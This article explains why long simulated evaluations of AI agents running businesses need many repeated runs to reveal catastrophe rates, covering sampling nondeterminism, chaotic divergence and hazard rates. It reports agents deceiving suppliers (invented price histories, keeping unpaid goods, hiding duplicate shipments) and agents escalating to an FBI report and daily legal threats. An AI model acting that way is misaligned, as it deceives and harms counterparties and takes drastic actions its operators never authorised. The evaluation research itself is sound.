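# Why one run of a long simulation can miss a catastrophe, and how repeated runs reveal it

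## What a long simulated evaluation measures, and what one run of it is

A long simulated evaluation is a test in which an AI system manages an imaginary business, town or market for months of simulated time. The system is usually a large language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text that writes replies to the text it is given) plus software that turns some of its replies into actions. The testers base the result on the state of the business, town or market at the end.

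Such tests multiplied in 2025 and 2026, as developers began to expect AI systems to work on their own for long stretches. Small differences in the first days of a test can grow over a simulated year, a problem that tests made of many short questions mostly don't have. The same model under the same settings may therefore do well in most runs and go bankrupt in a few, and a single run shows only one of these outcomes.

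### From the first morning to the final balance

Much of the current work on long simulations descends from *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which gave a language model $500 and a simulated vending machine, and left it to find suppliers, order goods and set prices. *Vending-Bench 2*, the successor from their company, Andon Labs, lasts one simulated year. The model searches the internet for wholesalers, bargains with them by e-mail and moves goods from a storeroom to the machine. It pays $2 a day for the location. Sales depend on price, weekday, season and weather. If the model misses the fee for more than ten days in a row, the simulation stops early. Otherwise it runs to the end of the year, and the score is the money in the bank. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

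*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest step-by-step account of a single day in such a simulation. In it, one model manages 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days. Each morning the simulator delivers any orders that are due, deducts rent and fees, and sends the model a short report on cash, profit, stock and coming holidays. The model then calls tools, which are commands that the surrounding software carries out. Some look up sales records or the weather forecast, and others change prices, buy stock or send staff to refill a machine. After each call the model gets a result or an error message, and a valid action changes the simulated world at once. When the model closes the day, the simulator draws customers' purchases at random, with odds that depend on what is on the shelves and at what price. It then records the sales and the cost of staff visits. The score after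 day 180 is cash plus unexpired stock valued at cost.

Each day starts from the state the previous days left. If the model orders goods on day 40, they are due on day 43. If they keep for 30 days, any still unsold by about day 73 are a loss, and the cash spent on them was unavailable in the meantime. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives this as a reason agents are hard to test: mistakes "can propagate and compound".

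Long evaluations can also simulate a start-up or a town. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) puts a model in charge of a start-up with $200,000. About a third of the clients are secretly untrustworthy, and the model has to identify them from its own failed contracts. The simulation runs for hundreds of turns, ending after a year or when the funds drop below zero, and the result is a single figure, the company's final funds. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) puts ten AI agents in a town where they move about, trade, vote on rules and can die if they run out of energy. It scores each town on eleven indicators, including how many agents are still alive after fifteen days. No agents survived in two of the five towns.

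### Five hundred questions against one year

An ordinary test of a language model consists of many short items. In a test of 500 questions, each answer moves the final score by 0.2 percentage points, and good and bad luck on individual questions largely cancels out. Even if every answer were a coin toss, the score would typically differ from 50% by only about two points. Measured variation is of a similar size. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a benchmark of 500 programming tasks ten times for each of several coding agents, and the gap between an agent's best and worst overall scores was 2.2 to 6.0 points.

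A formula in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), a study of tests for code-writing models, makes the reason visible. Take N problems and let the model attempt each of them R times. Write B for the variance between problems (some are harder than others) and W for the average variance between attempts at the same problem. Then

variance of the score = (B + W/R) / N.

With 500 problems and one attempt at each, N is 500 and R is 1, so both kinds of variance shrink by a factor of 500, and one pass through the list gives a fairly steady score. A simulated shop is only one world, so N is 1, and after a single pass R is also 1, so neither variance shrinks. The score is still subject to all of W, the luck of that particular year, and all of B, since another shop in another town might have suited the model better or worse.

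The thousands of actions in a year in the shop can't take the place of the 500 questions, because the actions depend on one another. A model that misreads a delivery date in the first week makes its next hundred decisions in a shop with empty shelves. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, gives a parallel example from network simulation, where a million data packets from one simulated network amount to "one experimental unit, observed a million times".

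### Runs, replicates and seeds

A *run* is one pass through the simulation, from its starting state to its end or to an early collapse. Its *horizon* is its length, in simulated time or number of actions. Horizons vary a lot. A slide from a talk by Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, published by AI Engineer (2026), lists 2,000 turns for Vending-Bench 2 and 175 or fewer for the other benchmarks on it. The comparison is rough because, as AI Engineer reports, Petersson had not surveyed every benchmark.

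The *trajectory* of a run is the full sequence of its states and actions. Bjarnason and colleagues define their coding agents' trajectories as all messages from the model and the environment, concatenated in order. Usage differs between publications. Anthropic calls an attempt at a task a "trial" and its record a "transcript" or "trajectory", and distinguishes both from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the trial ends. If an agent finishes by writing that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

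A *replicate* is a new run of the same system, from the start, under the same stated conditions. Replicates can differ even if they share a *seed*, the number that fixes the simulator's random events, such as weather or demand. Two runs with the same seed start in the same world and draw on the same random numbers, but the seed usually does not fix what the model writes. If the model sets a different price on day 3 in one run, the customers buy different things.

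In AutoVend, Shi and colleagues ran each of five language models three times in one frozen world with one seed. For three of the models, the standard deviation of the final assets (the typical distance of a run from the average) was around 11% of the average. For Kimi K3, it was 45.6%. They also wrote a conventional stock-control program with fixed rules and ran it under three different seeds, and its results varied by 1.1%. Three runs per model is very few, and the percentages would shift with more. Still, the contrast is large, and it indicates that most of the spread came from the models' own choices and their consequences.

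### A shop that fails one run in ten

An invented example illustrates the remaining terms. A language model runs a simulated shop for 365 days. In 90% of runs, the shop ends the year with about $10,000. In the other 10%, it goes bankrupt and ends with $0.

These two endings and their probabilities make up the *outcome distribution*, which is the set of all end results the same system could produce and how likely each one is. The *mean* is the average over that distribution, here 0.9 × $10,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $9,000, although no run ends near $9,000. The *median* is the middle result when all results are sorted by size. Here it is $10,000, and it would still be $10,000 if four runs in ten went bankrupt. The *tail* is the rare, extreme end of the distribution, and from here on it always means the bad end. A *catastrophe* is an outcome past a threshold that the testers fixed before the runs, in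 this case bankruptcy. The *catastrophe rate* is the probability that a run ends in a catastrophe, which is 10% for the shop.

Suppose a tester runs the shop once. Nine times in ten the result is about $10,000 and no bankruptcy. A system that never goes bankrupt would have produced the same result, so the tester can hardly tell the two apart. One time in ten the result is $0, and the tester may reject a system that does well in nine runs out of ten. Either figure is an accurate record of its run, but it is an error to read it as a description of the system. The average of 500 separate runs would typically fall within about $130 of the shop's true average of $9,000, while a single run is either $1,000 too high or $9,000 too low.

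One run can show that an outcome is possible, such as the system going bankrupt or making money in a given year. Estimating how often each outcome happens takes more runs, because it depends on the whole distribution of outcomes. A single run without a catastrophe is therefore weak evidence that catastrophes are rare.

Some real distributions have roughly the same shape as the invented one, though they are less tidy. In the original Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model, started each of its five runs with $500 and finished with a mean of $2,218. Its worst run ended at $476, and in at least one run it sold nothing. Backlund and Petersson found that every model they tested had runs that went badly wrong. In YC-Bench, He and colleagues ran each model three times and report that several went bankrupt at least once.

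Backlund and Petersson also had a person play the game once, for five hours. The person finished with $844, which was better than every model's worst run, and so ranked first by worst run. But with one attempt, the worst result is also the average and the best. As they point out, each model had five chances to produce a bad outcome and the person had one. They think people probably vary less than the models did, which may well be true, but one game can't confirm it.

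### Why testers run so few

Money is the plainest reason for running a long simulation only a few times. In September 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) put the fees for one simulated year at $104 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, $476 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and $810 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Thirty runs with GPT-6 Astra alone, in one simulated world, would cost $24,300. Researchers with small budgets reach their limit sooner. *The Energy Society* (2026), which simulates agents that compete or cooperate for the energy they need to stay active, says that scarce computing power limited the number of replications, among other things, and offers its results only as evidence of possible dynamics.

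Long simulations also take a lot of time. A run of the first Vending-Bench took five to ten hours. The town in Emergence World is synchronized with the actual time in New York, so simulating fifteen days takes fifteen real days. Testers can run several simulations in parallel to shorten the wait, but this doesn't reduce the cost.

The third reason is habit. According to Bjarnason and colleagues, most researchers run a coding agent once on each task and report the share it solved. This loses some precision, but the result is still an average over hundreds of tasks. When researchers follow the same habit with a simulation that has one world and one final number, they get a single observation. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025), which simulates an internet forum, names reliance on single runs as a critical limitation of earlier studies in its field. Its own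 results come from 30 runs with different seeds.

Thirty runs is unusual, as most of the business simulations use three to six per model and publish the average. For the shop above, an average of $8,000 over five runs could come from one bankruptcy and four better years, or from five mediocre years. Emergence World ran each of its towns several times and found that the broad course of events was consistent while the numbers varied, but the figures it prints come from one "representative" run per town.

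## Finding what makes identical runs differ

Differences between replicates can enter in several ways: through the model's choice of words, the arithmetic on the machines that run it, the simulator's random events, data from outside the simulation, and calls to the model that fail. Some of these belong to the system that the testers want to measure, and others are faults in the test. (A change in the wording of the prompt alters results too, but then the runs are no longer replicates.)

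### The draw behind each word

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. *Temperature* is the setting that controls how much chance there is in the draw. As Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, writes it out, the software divides each score z by the temperature T first, so that

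probability of a token ∝ e^(z/T).

Suppose a model is writing an order for cola, and at temperature 1 the next token has a 60% chance of being "20" and a 40% chance of being "40". Two runs that reach this point will order different amounts 48% of the time. The probabilities become 69% and 31% at temperature 0.5, and 55% and 45% at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the software always picks the token with the highest score, so the output should be the same every time, "at least theoretically", as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) puts it.

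Some services accept a seed, separate from the simulator's, that is meant to fix the model's own random draws. Microsoft warns in its documentation that replies can still vary with the same seed, and that they generally vary more when the length limit is higher. Testers can't always choose the temperature either. Claude 5 Sonnet ignores that setting, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

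### Why temperature 0 still varies

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in a 16-bit format common for language models. In that format, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 then gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Starting with 1 + 0.0016 gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

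The order changes because servers process each request in a batch with other users' requests, and the size of the batch affects how the chips split up long sums. Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines Lab, which named changes in batch size, caused by changing server load, as the main reason hosted models give varying replies. A tester who sends the same request at a busy hour and at a quiet one may therefore get slightly different scores. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that when the top two tokens are nearly tied, a difference in the last digit is enough to change which one is chosen.

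Yuan and colleagues recorded such a case. For the next word in an answer, a model on one hardware set-up gave "have" a probability of 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. On another set-up, it gave "have" 43.91% and "know" 49.75%. They tested four small models at temperature 0 on twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On a mathematics contest, the standard deviation of one model's accuracy across the twelve combinations was 9.15 percentage points, but it was zero with 32-bit arithmetic.

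Engineers can remove most of this variation on servers they control. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode that makes the sums independent of the batch. In one test of 50 trials, the ordinary mode produced up to 18 different outputs for the same text, and the new mode produced one. The new mode also accepts a seed for each request, so even replies at higher temperatures become repeatable. The average slowdown was about 34%. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documents a similar mode, still in beta, for another server program and lists open-weight models that work with it. Whoever runs the server has to switch such a mode on, so testers who use a model through its developer's service depend on what the developer offers.

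A simulation still needs repeating when the temperature is set to 0. In the coding tests of Bjarnason and colleagues, this setting did not reduce the spread between runs, and for one agent the standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. The setting can also change the average score. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for programming, solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0. Farid found that a small reasoning model did best at its vendor's recommended 0.6, and that below this it repeated the same step until it ran out of tokens. A simulation at temperature 0 may therefore measure a worse system than the one people use.

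### Chance in the simulated world and outside it

A simulated town's rain and customer purchases come from a random number generator, which turns a seed into a long list of numbers that look random. The same seed always gives the same list, but two runs with the same seed can still have different weather if the simulator uses one list for both weather and purchases. A shop with empty shelves may use fewer numbers, which changes the numbers that determine later weather. A programmer can prevent this by using separate lists for weather and purchases.

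A random seed does not control data from outside the simulation. An agent that searches the live web may find different suppliers and prices in December than in July. The town in Emergence World uses real New York time, so two runs that start a week apart have different dates. Tools can also respond at different speeds. Bjarnason and colleagues mention this as a possible source of variation but did not measure it separately. If other language models play the suppliers or customers, their replies vary for the same reasons as the tested model's.

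Calls to a model can also fail. The service may refuse a request because the tester has sent too many in a minute, or the reply may reach its length limit before it contains an answer. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) reports that raising the limit alone from 256 to 512 tokens increased the share of 1,319 mathematics problems a model solved from 51.55% to 92.04%. At 256 tokens, 59.2% of its replies were cut off. When no answer arrives in a simulation, the software can try again, skip the turn or enter a default such as "order nothing". If it enters the default, the shelves may be empty a few days later, and the final balance won't show that the model never made the decision.

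### How a small gap grows

The starting difference can be tiny. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz studied air currents with a model of only three variables and found that runs from almost identical starting values moved far apart. His equations contained no randomness. As Farid notes, this *sensitive dependence on initial conditions* limits how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather, however accurate the measurements. For as long as the gap d between two runs is small, it grows roughly as

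d(t) ≈ d0 · e^(λt),

where d0 is the gap at the start, t is the time and λ is the growth rate, known as the Lyapunov exponent. If λ is positive, the gap doubles every 0.69/λ units of time. The growth stops when the gap is as large as the system allows, since two forecasts can't differ by more than the whole range of possible weather. To reach a size D, the gap needs a time of about ln(D/d0)/λ.

If the balances of two simulated shops differ by $1 on the first day and λ is 0.05 per day, the gap doubles about every two weeks. It grows to about $4.50 after 30 days, $90 after 90 days and $8,100 after 180 days. In a test that ended after a month, the two shops would look practically equal. If the best and worst possible balances are $10,000 apart, the gap fills that range on day 184. A starting gap of one cent, a hundred times smaller, fills it on day 276, which is only 92 days later and still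 well within the year.

For language-model agents, this is only an analogy. Two air temperatures can differ by any amount, but an agent makes discrete choices, such as ordering 20 cans or 40. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) studied how such jumps affect the growth of small differences in a small reasoning model at temperature 0. They slightly altered the numbers that represent the prompt and compared the resulting texts. In about 90% of the pairs, the texts were identical at first, while the difference was only in the model's internal numbers and sometimes shrank. Then one token differed, and the two runs separated quickly. The jumps prevented a robust estimate of λ, so Jaca and colleagues counted the tokens up to the first difference instead. According to Farid, nobody has yet measured λ for text generation, and in a simulated business it would depend on the rules of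 the business as well as on the model.

Another mismatch is that Lorenz's two runs differ only at the start, whereas an agent at an ordinary temperature makes a new random draw for every token. Its runs can therefore drift apart even in a world that doesn't amplify small differences. Some worlds also shrink differences between runs. If both shops fill their shelves every Monday, any difference in their weekend stock disappears, but no later decision can undo a bankruptcy.

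A difference between runs also needs something to carry it forward. Jaca and colleagues limited how much of the preceding text their model could use. At a range of settings, the altered prompt fell outside that limit before it had changed a single token, so the generated texts stayed identical. In a simulated shop, the stock and cash carry a difference forward even if the decision that caused it is no longer in the model's context.

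### Where coding agents part

Bjarnason and colleagues traced how identical runs of software-repair agents begin to differ. They combined three models with two scaffolds (the software that carries out a model's commands) and two temperature settings. Ten runs of each combination produced 60,000 trajectories. The best and worst total scores for a combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. With one scaffold, for example, Qwen3-32B solved 21.4% of the tasks in its worst run and 26.4% in its best.

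Chance played a much larger part on single tasks. With the same scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts at each task, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time, so its result varied between attempts on 37.4% of the tasks. This variation is the better guide to a long simulation because a long simulation has only one world.

The trajectories usually diverged within the first 1% of their length. For DeepSWE-preview, the median pair of runs diverged at the fifth token at temperature 1 and at the 56th token at temperature 0. In one case at temperature 0, two runs of Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens about a bug in Django, a toolkit for building websites, before one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first looked for the code in a single file, put its fix in the wrong place and failed. The second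 searched the whole folder, looked at the code more carefully and succeeded.

Runs that diverge often still end with the same result. DeepSWE-preview failed 47.1% of the tasks on all five attempts and solved 15.5% on all five, so on more than six tasks in ten, the attempts had the same outcome even though their texts differed. Bjarnason and colleagues expect early differences to matter more in longer tasks, which seems likely, but they did not test this.

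### One supply chain, run twice

In *MANGO Arena*, Amar (2026) repeated a simulation in which the state of a business does carry differences forward. Copies of one language model run four companies. A Retailer buys from a Distributor, which buys from a Factory, which buys from a Supplier. A game lasts twelve periods, and an order normally takes three periods to arrive. In each period, a fresh call gives the model its company's stock, cash and recent history, and public messages from the other companies, but not its own earlier reasoning. In half the games, a fire in period 5 destroys the Supplier's stock and stops its production for three periods.

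The main measure is the bullwhip ratio, the variance of a company's orders divided by the variance of customer demand. A Retailer that orders exactly what its customers ask for has a ratio of 1. In most supply chains, swings in orders grow from one company to the next, as a whip's movement grows towards its tip.

Amar played the games with three seeds and then repeated them for two of the models with, by her description, identical prompts, seeds and settings. These are the ratios for one of the two, GPT-6 Luna, in the games with the fire:

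| Seed | Retailer, round 1 | Retailer, round 2 | Factory, round 1 | Factory, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 | 13.6 | 88.6 | 132.6 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 8.5 | 6.9 | 113.4 |
| 3 | 14.2 | 14.3 | 83.1 | 52.2 |
| Mean | 10.5 | 12.1 | 59.5 | 99.4 |

With seed 2, the Factory's ratio rose from 6.9 to 113.4 while the Retailer's barely changed, although customer demand was the same in both games.

The two rounds also support conflicting conclusions about the fire, and someone who had seen only one round could have published its result in good faith. In round 2, the Factory's average ratio was 17.1 without the fire and 99.4 with it, so the fire seems to make order swings about six times as large. In round 1, the averages were 63.6 without the fire and 59.5 with it, so it seems to make no difference.

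In an earlier draft, Amar blamed failed calls for Luna's results in round 1. Eight of the model's 288 calls failed because they exceeded a limit on requests per minute, and the software recorded each one as an order of zero units and a broken rule. But in the games with the fire, none of Luna's calls failed in either round, so failed calls can't explain the jump from 6.9 to 113.4. Amar now calls that explanation incomplete and attributes the jump to the model's random sampling, which the chain amplified. Failed calls still affect the comparison of the two rounds, because they occurred in the no-fire games that produced the 63.6.

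The settings also differed slightly between the rounds. Amar raised the reply limit from 4,000 to 12,000 tokens, lengthened the pauses before retries and sent fewer calls at once. These changes probably mattered little in the games with the fire, since no call failed there. Rounding on the provider's servers could also have changed a token, and the data can't separate this from sampling, so it is safer to say only that the jump came from the model's side.

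Some findings held in both rounds. Both models amplified demand at every company in the chain more than a program that simply passes orders on. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the other repeated model, also amplified demand more than a textbook stock rule throughout.

### Comparing the spreads

To separate the model's side from the simulator's, testers can run several replicates with one seed, do the same with other seeds, and compare the spreads. Differences between runs with the same seed come from the model's side, provided that the seed really fixes the simulated events and no outside data or failed calls interfere. Differences between seeds come from both sides. Write w for the average variance among runs with the same seed, R for the number of runs per seed, and m for the variance of the seeds' averages. An average of R runs still contains w/R of the model's variance, so the part that is due to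 the seeds is about

s = m − w/R.

Luna's games with the fire include two runs for each of three seeds. At the Retailer, w is 1.9 and m is 12.5, so s is about 11.5. The corresponding standard deviations are 1.4 from the model's side and 3.4 from the demand that the seed fixes. At the Factory, w is 2,372 and m is only 741, which puts s below zero. Since a variance can't be negative, this means that variation from the model's side (a standard deviation of about 49) is enough to account for all the differences between the seeds.

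Demand can still matter at the Factory. Amar also had the textbook stock rule play the same games. The rule is a fixed program that makes no random choices, so only the seed can change its results. Its Factory ratio with the fire averaged 101.0, with a standard deviation of 51.1. The seed's effect there can therefore be large, and two runs per seed are too few to detect it on Luna. In AutoVend, the fixed program varied by only 1.1% between seeds. The relative effects of the seed and the player's random choices differ between simulators, so testers have to measure them in their own.

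The same approach can divide up the model's side, if the testers control the server. They start with as much as possible held fixed and release one thing at a time:

| Released at this step | What can now make runs differ |
|---|---|
| Nothing: deterministic server mode, both seeds fixed, outside data saved and replayed | Failed calls and software faults |
| The server's deterministic mode | Also rounding |
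| The seed for the model's draws | Also random sampling |
| The simulator's seed | Also simulated events |
| The saved outside data | Also changes in the outside world |

If two runs differ at the first step, something is wrong with the test, and the testers should find the fault before they do more runs. At the later steps, the increases in spread don't measure each source separately, because once a gap between runs has grown as far as the system allows, its size doesn't depend on what started it. Rounding alone may produce nearly as much spread as rounding and sampling together, which would fit the finding of Bjarnason and colleagues that their agents varied as much at temperature 0 as at higher settings. Eliminating one source may therefore not reduce the spread.

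## Defining the catastrophe and tracing how it builds up

Repeated runs of a simulation end in different ways, and testers have to decide which endings count as catastrophes before they can calculate a catastrophe rate. The rate depends heavily on that decision. In one benchmark, two sensible definitions of financial failure give rates of 11% and 19% for the same 90 runs.

### Bankruptcy, large losses and forbidden acts

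*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 language models 100,000 yuan each and had them run online stores for a simulated year, five times per model. If a model's bank balance was negative on ten mornings in a row, the model went bankrupt and the run stopped.

Bankruptcy of this kind is an *absorbing state*, which a run cannot leave once it enters. The death of all agents in a simulated town is another. Absorbing states are convenient thresholds because the simulator records them and nobody has to interpret a log, but someone still has to choose the rule that defines them. Ten of the 90 runs went bankrupt, but 17 had at least one morning with a negative balance. One run of Claude Opus 4.6 had fifteen such mornings, scattered over the year, and survived. A stricter rule that counted any negative morning as failure would also include some shops that were merely careless.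 On 66 of the 177 negative mornings, the agent had enough sales revenue in its shopping platform account to cover the gap but had not transferred it to the bank.

A bankruptcy rule can also be too lenient. Qwen3.7-Max never went bankrupt, but its worst year ended with ¥6,290, a loss of 94%. Testers who care about such years can set the threshold at a smaller loss, such as half the starting money. They also have to choose when to measure the loss, because a threshold on the daily bank balance could count a normal investment as a catastrophe. Models pay for stock weeks before the revenue arrives, and in 49 of the 90 runs the bank balance was at its lowest in January.

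Other catastrophes don't appear in the accounts. In September 2026, Andon Labs reported that three new models had deceived suppliers in its vending-machine simulations. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments as a written policy. GPT-6 Sol also averaged $14,428, the second-best result at the time, so a threshold in dollars would not flag it. To count such acts, testers have to name the forbidden act and search the log of every run for it. This takes more judgement than reading a balance, because a false statement to a supplier can be a lie or a mistake. A few written examples of what counts and what doesn't help different readers to count the same way.

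The definition should also say whether a run still counts if it recovers. A shop that is down 60% in March may be in profit by December, so "down 60% at any time" and "down 60% at the end" give different counts. A forbidden act usually doesn't raise this question, because later good behaviour doesn't undo it. If testers count a run as soon as it crosses the threshold, the crossing works as an absorbing state in the count, even if the simulation continues.

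### Why the threshold comes before the runs

Suppose five runs of the invented shop end with $10,300, $10,100, $9,900, $9,700 and $4,200. A tester who sets the threshold after seeing these results can choose "less than $5,000" and report a catastrophe rate of 20%, or choose bankruptcy and report 0%. Either threshold would have been reasonable before the runs, but the tester now knows which rate each one gives, and could get 0% for any system by setting the threshold just below its worst run.

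Testers can also overstate the count without meaning to. The log of a simulated year is thousands of messages long, and many different events in it might look catastrophic. Suppose there are ten such events, all independent, and each happens in 1% of runs. The chance that five runs contain at least one of them is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. If the tester finds one, calls it the catastrophe and reports that it happened in one run out of five, the tester will have published a rate of 20% for an event that happens in 1% of runs.

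An unplanned discovery is still worth publishing. The tester can estimate how often the event happens by writing down a definition of it and then counting the events that fit in new runs.

### From a daily hazard to a yearly rate

With the threshold fixed, the next thing to work out is how the risk grows with the length of a run. The *hazard* h is the probability that the catastrophe begins on a given day if it has not begun before. If h is the same every day, the shop gets through one day with probability 1 − h, through two days with probability (1 − h)², and through T days with probability (1 − h)^T. The catastrophe rate over T days is the rest:

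catastrophe rate = 1 − (1 − h)^T.

The invented shop goes bankrupt in 10% of its 365-day runs. If h is the daily chance of bankruptcy, assumed constant, then (1 − h)^365 = 0.9, so h = 1 − 0.9^(1/365), or about 0.029%. At that rate, only 0.9% of 30-day tests would end in bankruptcy, compared with 19% of two-year runs and 65% of ten-year runs. The two-year figure is slightly less than double the one-year figure because a shop that fails in the first year can't fail again in the second. A system can therefore seem almost perfectly safe in a month-long test but be too risky to leave running for years.

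Hazards are rarely constant, however. Write h₁ for the hazard on day 1, h₂ for day 2 and so on. The rate is then

1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_T).

Many different patterns of daily hazard produce the same yearly rate. Here are three versions of the shop, all with a rate of 10% over a year:

| Hazard | 30 days | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.9% | 10% | 19% |
| High at first, then falling | 4.5% | 10% | 10% |
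| Zero for 250 days, then constant | 0% | 10% | 36% |

In the second version, one shop in ten buys far too much stock on the first day and from then on has a 2% chance of bankruptcy each day. The other nine never fail. The average hazard starts at 0.2% a day. By day 100, most of the overstocked shops have gone bankrupt, and the average among the remaining shops has dropped to about 0.03%. The drop comes entirely from the loss of overstocked shops, since no individual shop has become safer.

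The third version resembles an agent with savings. In Vending-Bench 2, the starting $500 covers the daily fee for 250 days, so an agent that does nothing can't go bankrupt until about day 260. A test that stopped on day 200 would record no bankruptcies, no matter how many such agents it included.

A catastrophe rate measured over one time horizon can't be converted to a rate for another by formula alone. Recording the day of each catastrophe as well as the total number helps, because a cluster in the first month and a steady rate throughout the run require different extrapolations.

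### A bankruptcy that took four months

Fan and colleagues traced one bankruptcy day by day, and its hazard was far from constant. In their simulation, an agent can run up to four stores at once. It pays for stock immediately, but the platform holds sales revenue for nine days after shipping, and the agent itself must then transfer the money. No run had any revenue to transfer before day 15. Of the 576 suppliers, 152 are fraudulent, and some of these charge up to 50% more than an honest supplier's lowest price.

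In the documented run, Qwen3.5-Plus opened four stores on 1 January and spent about three fifths of its money on stock that month.

| Date | Bank balance | Units in warehouse | Storage fee that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | ¥100,000 | 0 | ¥0 |
| 3 January | ¥65,101 | 0 | ¥0 |
| 22 January | ¥29,070 | 1,028 | ¥74 |
| 1 April | ¥18,892 | 1,637 | ¥251 |
| 1 May | ¥15 | 1,570 | ¥426 |
| 2 May | −¥772 | 1,568 | ¥426 |
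| 9 May | −¥6,286 | 1,528 | ¥428 |
| 11 May | −¥3,968 | 291 | ¥57 |

The stores sold only 1,428 units in 130 days, and the unsold goods became more expensive to store the longer they stayed in the warehouse. Between 22 January and 1 May, the stock grew by about half and the charge per unit nearly quadrupled, so the daily storage fee became almost six times as large. The agent also placed half of its 24 orders with fraudulent suppliers at inflated prices, which used up cash it would need later.

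By May the agent was losing nearly ¥800 a day, and its balance first went negative on 2 May. One day before the limit, it closed three stores and sold off their stock, but this raised too little money, and the agent went bankrupt on 11 May. There was no late shock, and Fan and colleagues attribute the collapse to two days of buying in January and the storage costs that followed.

Under the ten-day rule, the business in this run could not have gone bankrupt before 11 May, but by the evening of 10 May bankruptcy was almost unavoidable. A 120-day test would have recorded the business as solvent. Testers could date the start of the catastrophe to the January purchases, the first negative balance or the bankruptcy itself. Any of the three works in the hazard formula, as long as the testers choose one beforehand and use it for every run.

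Fraud probably made this collapse worse, but fraud alone is not enough to ruin a business. GPT-5.6 Sol paid 18% of its purchasing money to fraudulent suppliers and still earned more than any other model, finishing with an average of ¥1.43 million. Fan and colleagues describe unsold stock as the more general cause of bankruptcy.

Two runs of GPT-5.5 went bankrupt on day 17, almost four months earlier than the run in the table, without having sold anything. In one of them, the bank balance no longer covered a single day's operating cost by 3 January. All three runs failed for related reasons.

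Four of the 18 models accounted for all ten bankruptcies. Qwen3.5-Plus failed in four runs out of five, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in two out of five each. GPT-5.5 still had the third-highest average, ¥702,000, so its three surviving runs must have averaged nearly ¥1.2 million. Every run used the same simulated world and seed. Apart from small variations in the suppliers' wording and advertised delivery times, the difference between a highly profitable year and a bankruptcy on day 17 came from what the model did.

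The hazard also depends on the model's strategy. Three models kept at least ¥15,000 in the bank throughout every run and never failed, but they finished sixth, tenth and eleventh by average assets. The two best earners kept the smallest average reserves of the fourteen models that stayed solvent. A developer who trains a model to maximise the average balance may therefore be training it to operate closer to insolvency.

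### Vending machines that stopped selling

In the original Vending-Bench, failures usually began with a delivery date. Backlund and Petersson tested models from early 2025, now long out of date, but the logs are still some of the best material on how a long run fails. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages, and the model could see only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, plus whatever notes it had saved.

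Typically, a model ordered goods and received an e-mail with the expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, it told a helper program to fill the machine. The goods were not due until later that day, so the helper reported an error. A person would have checked again in the afternoon, but many of the models treated the error as a serious failure and began working on a problem that did not exist.

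The models then acted in different ways. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close the business and, when the $2 fee kept leaving its account, reported this to the FBI as a cybercrime. In its worst run, o3-mini began writing its commands as ordinary text, which the software could not carry out, and continued for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had checked its stock once, before the delivery, sent the supplier daily legal threats with deadlines that shrank to one second.

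A bankruptcy threshold would have missed the first of these. When Sonnet gave up, it had $476 of its $500 left, enough to pay the daily fee for another 238 days. The longest run of any model reached day 222, and an agent that did nothing for that long would still have had $56. A threshold such as "no sales for 30 days" would fit this kind of failure better, but it would not be an absorbing state, because a run can recover from it. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote at message 245 that its business had failed. More than 800 messages later, it noticed the date on an old e-mail, worked out that the goods had arrived, and started selling again.

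The choice of threshold also affects which model looks safer. On average, o3-mini ended with a net worth of $907, less than half of Sonnet's, and its worst run was also lower, at $369. But o3-mini ended four of its five runs with more than it started with, while Sonnet did so in only three. With five runs each, a difference of one run is too small to rank the models.

A full memory may contribute to some failures, but it can't be the general cause. Once a model's history exceeds the 30,000 tokens it can see, it loses its earliest messages. Backlund and Petersson compared the average day on which each model's memory filled up with the average day on which it stopped selling. Across nine models the correlation was only 0.167, but this is weak evidence because the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.56 to 0.75. The individual cases are stronger evidence. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling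 on day 8 on average, but its memory was not full until day 32. Sonnet continued for 51 days after its memory was full. Backlund and Petersson also tested GPT-4o mini with memories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and it did worse with more memory.

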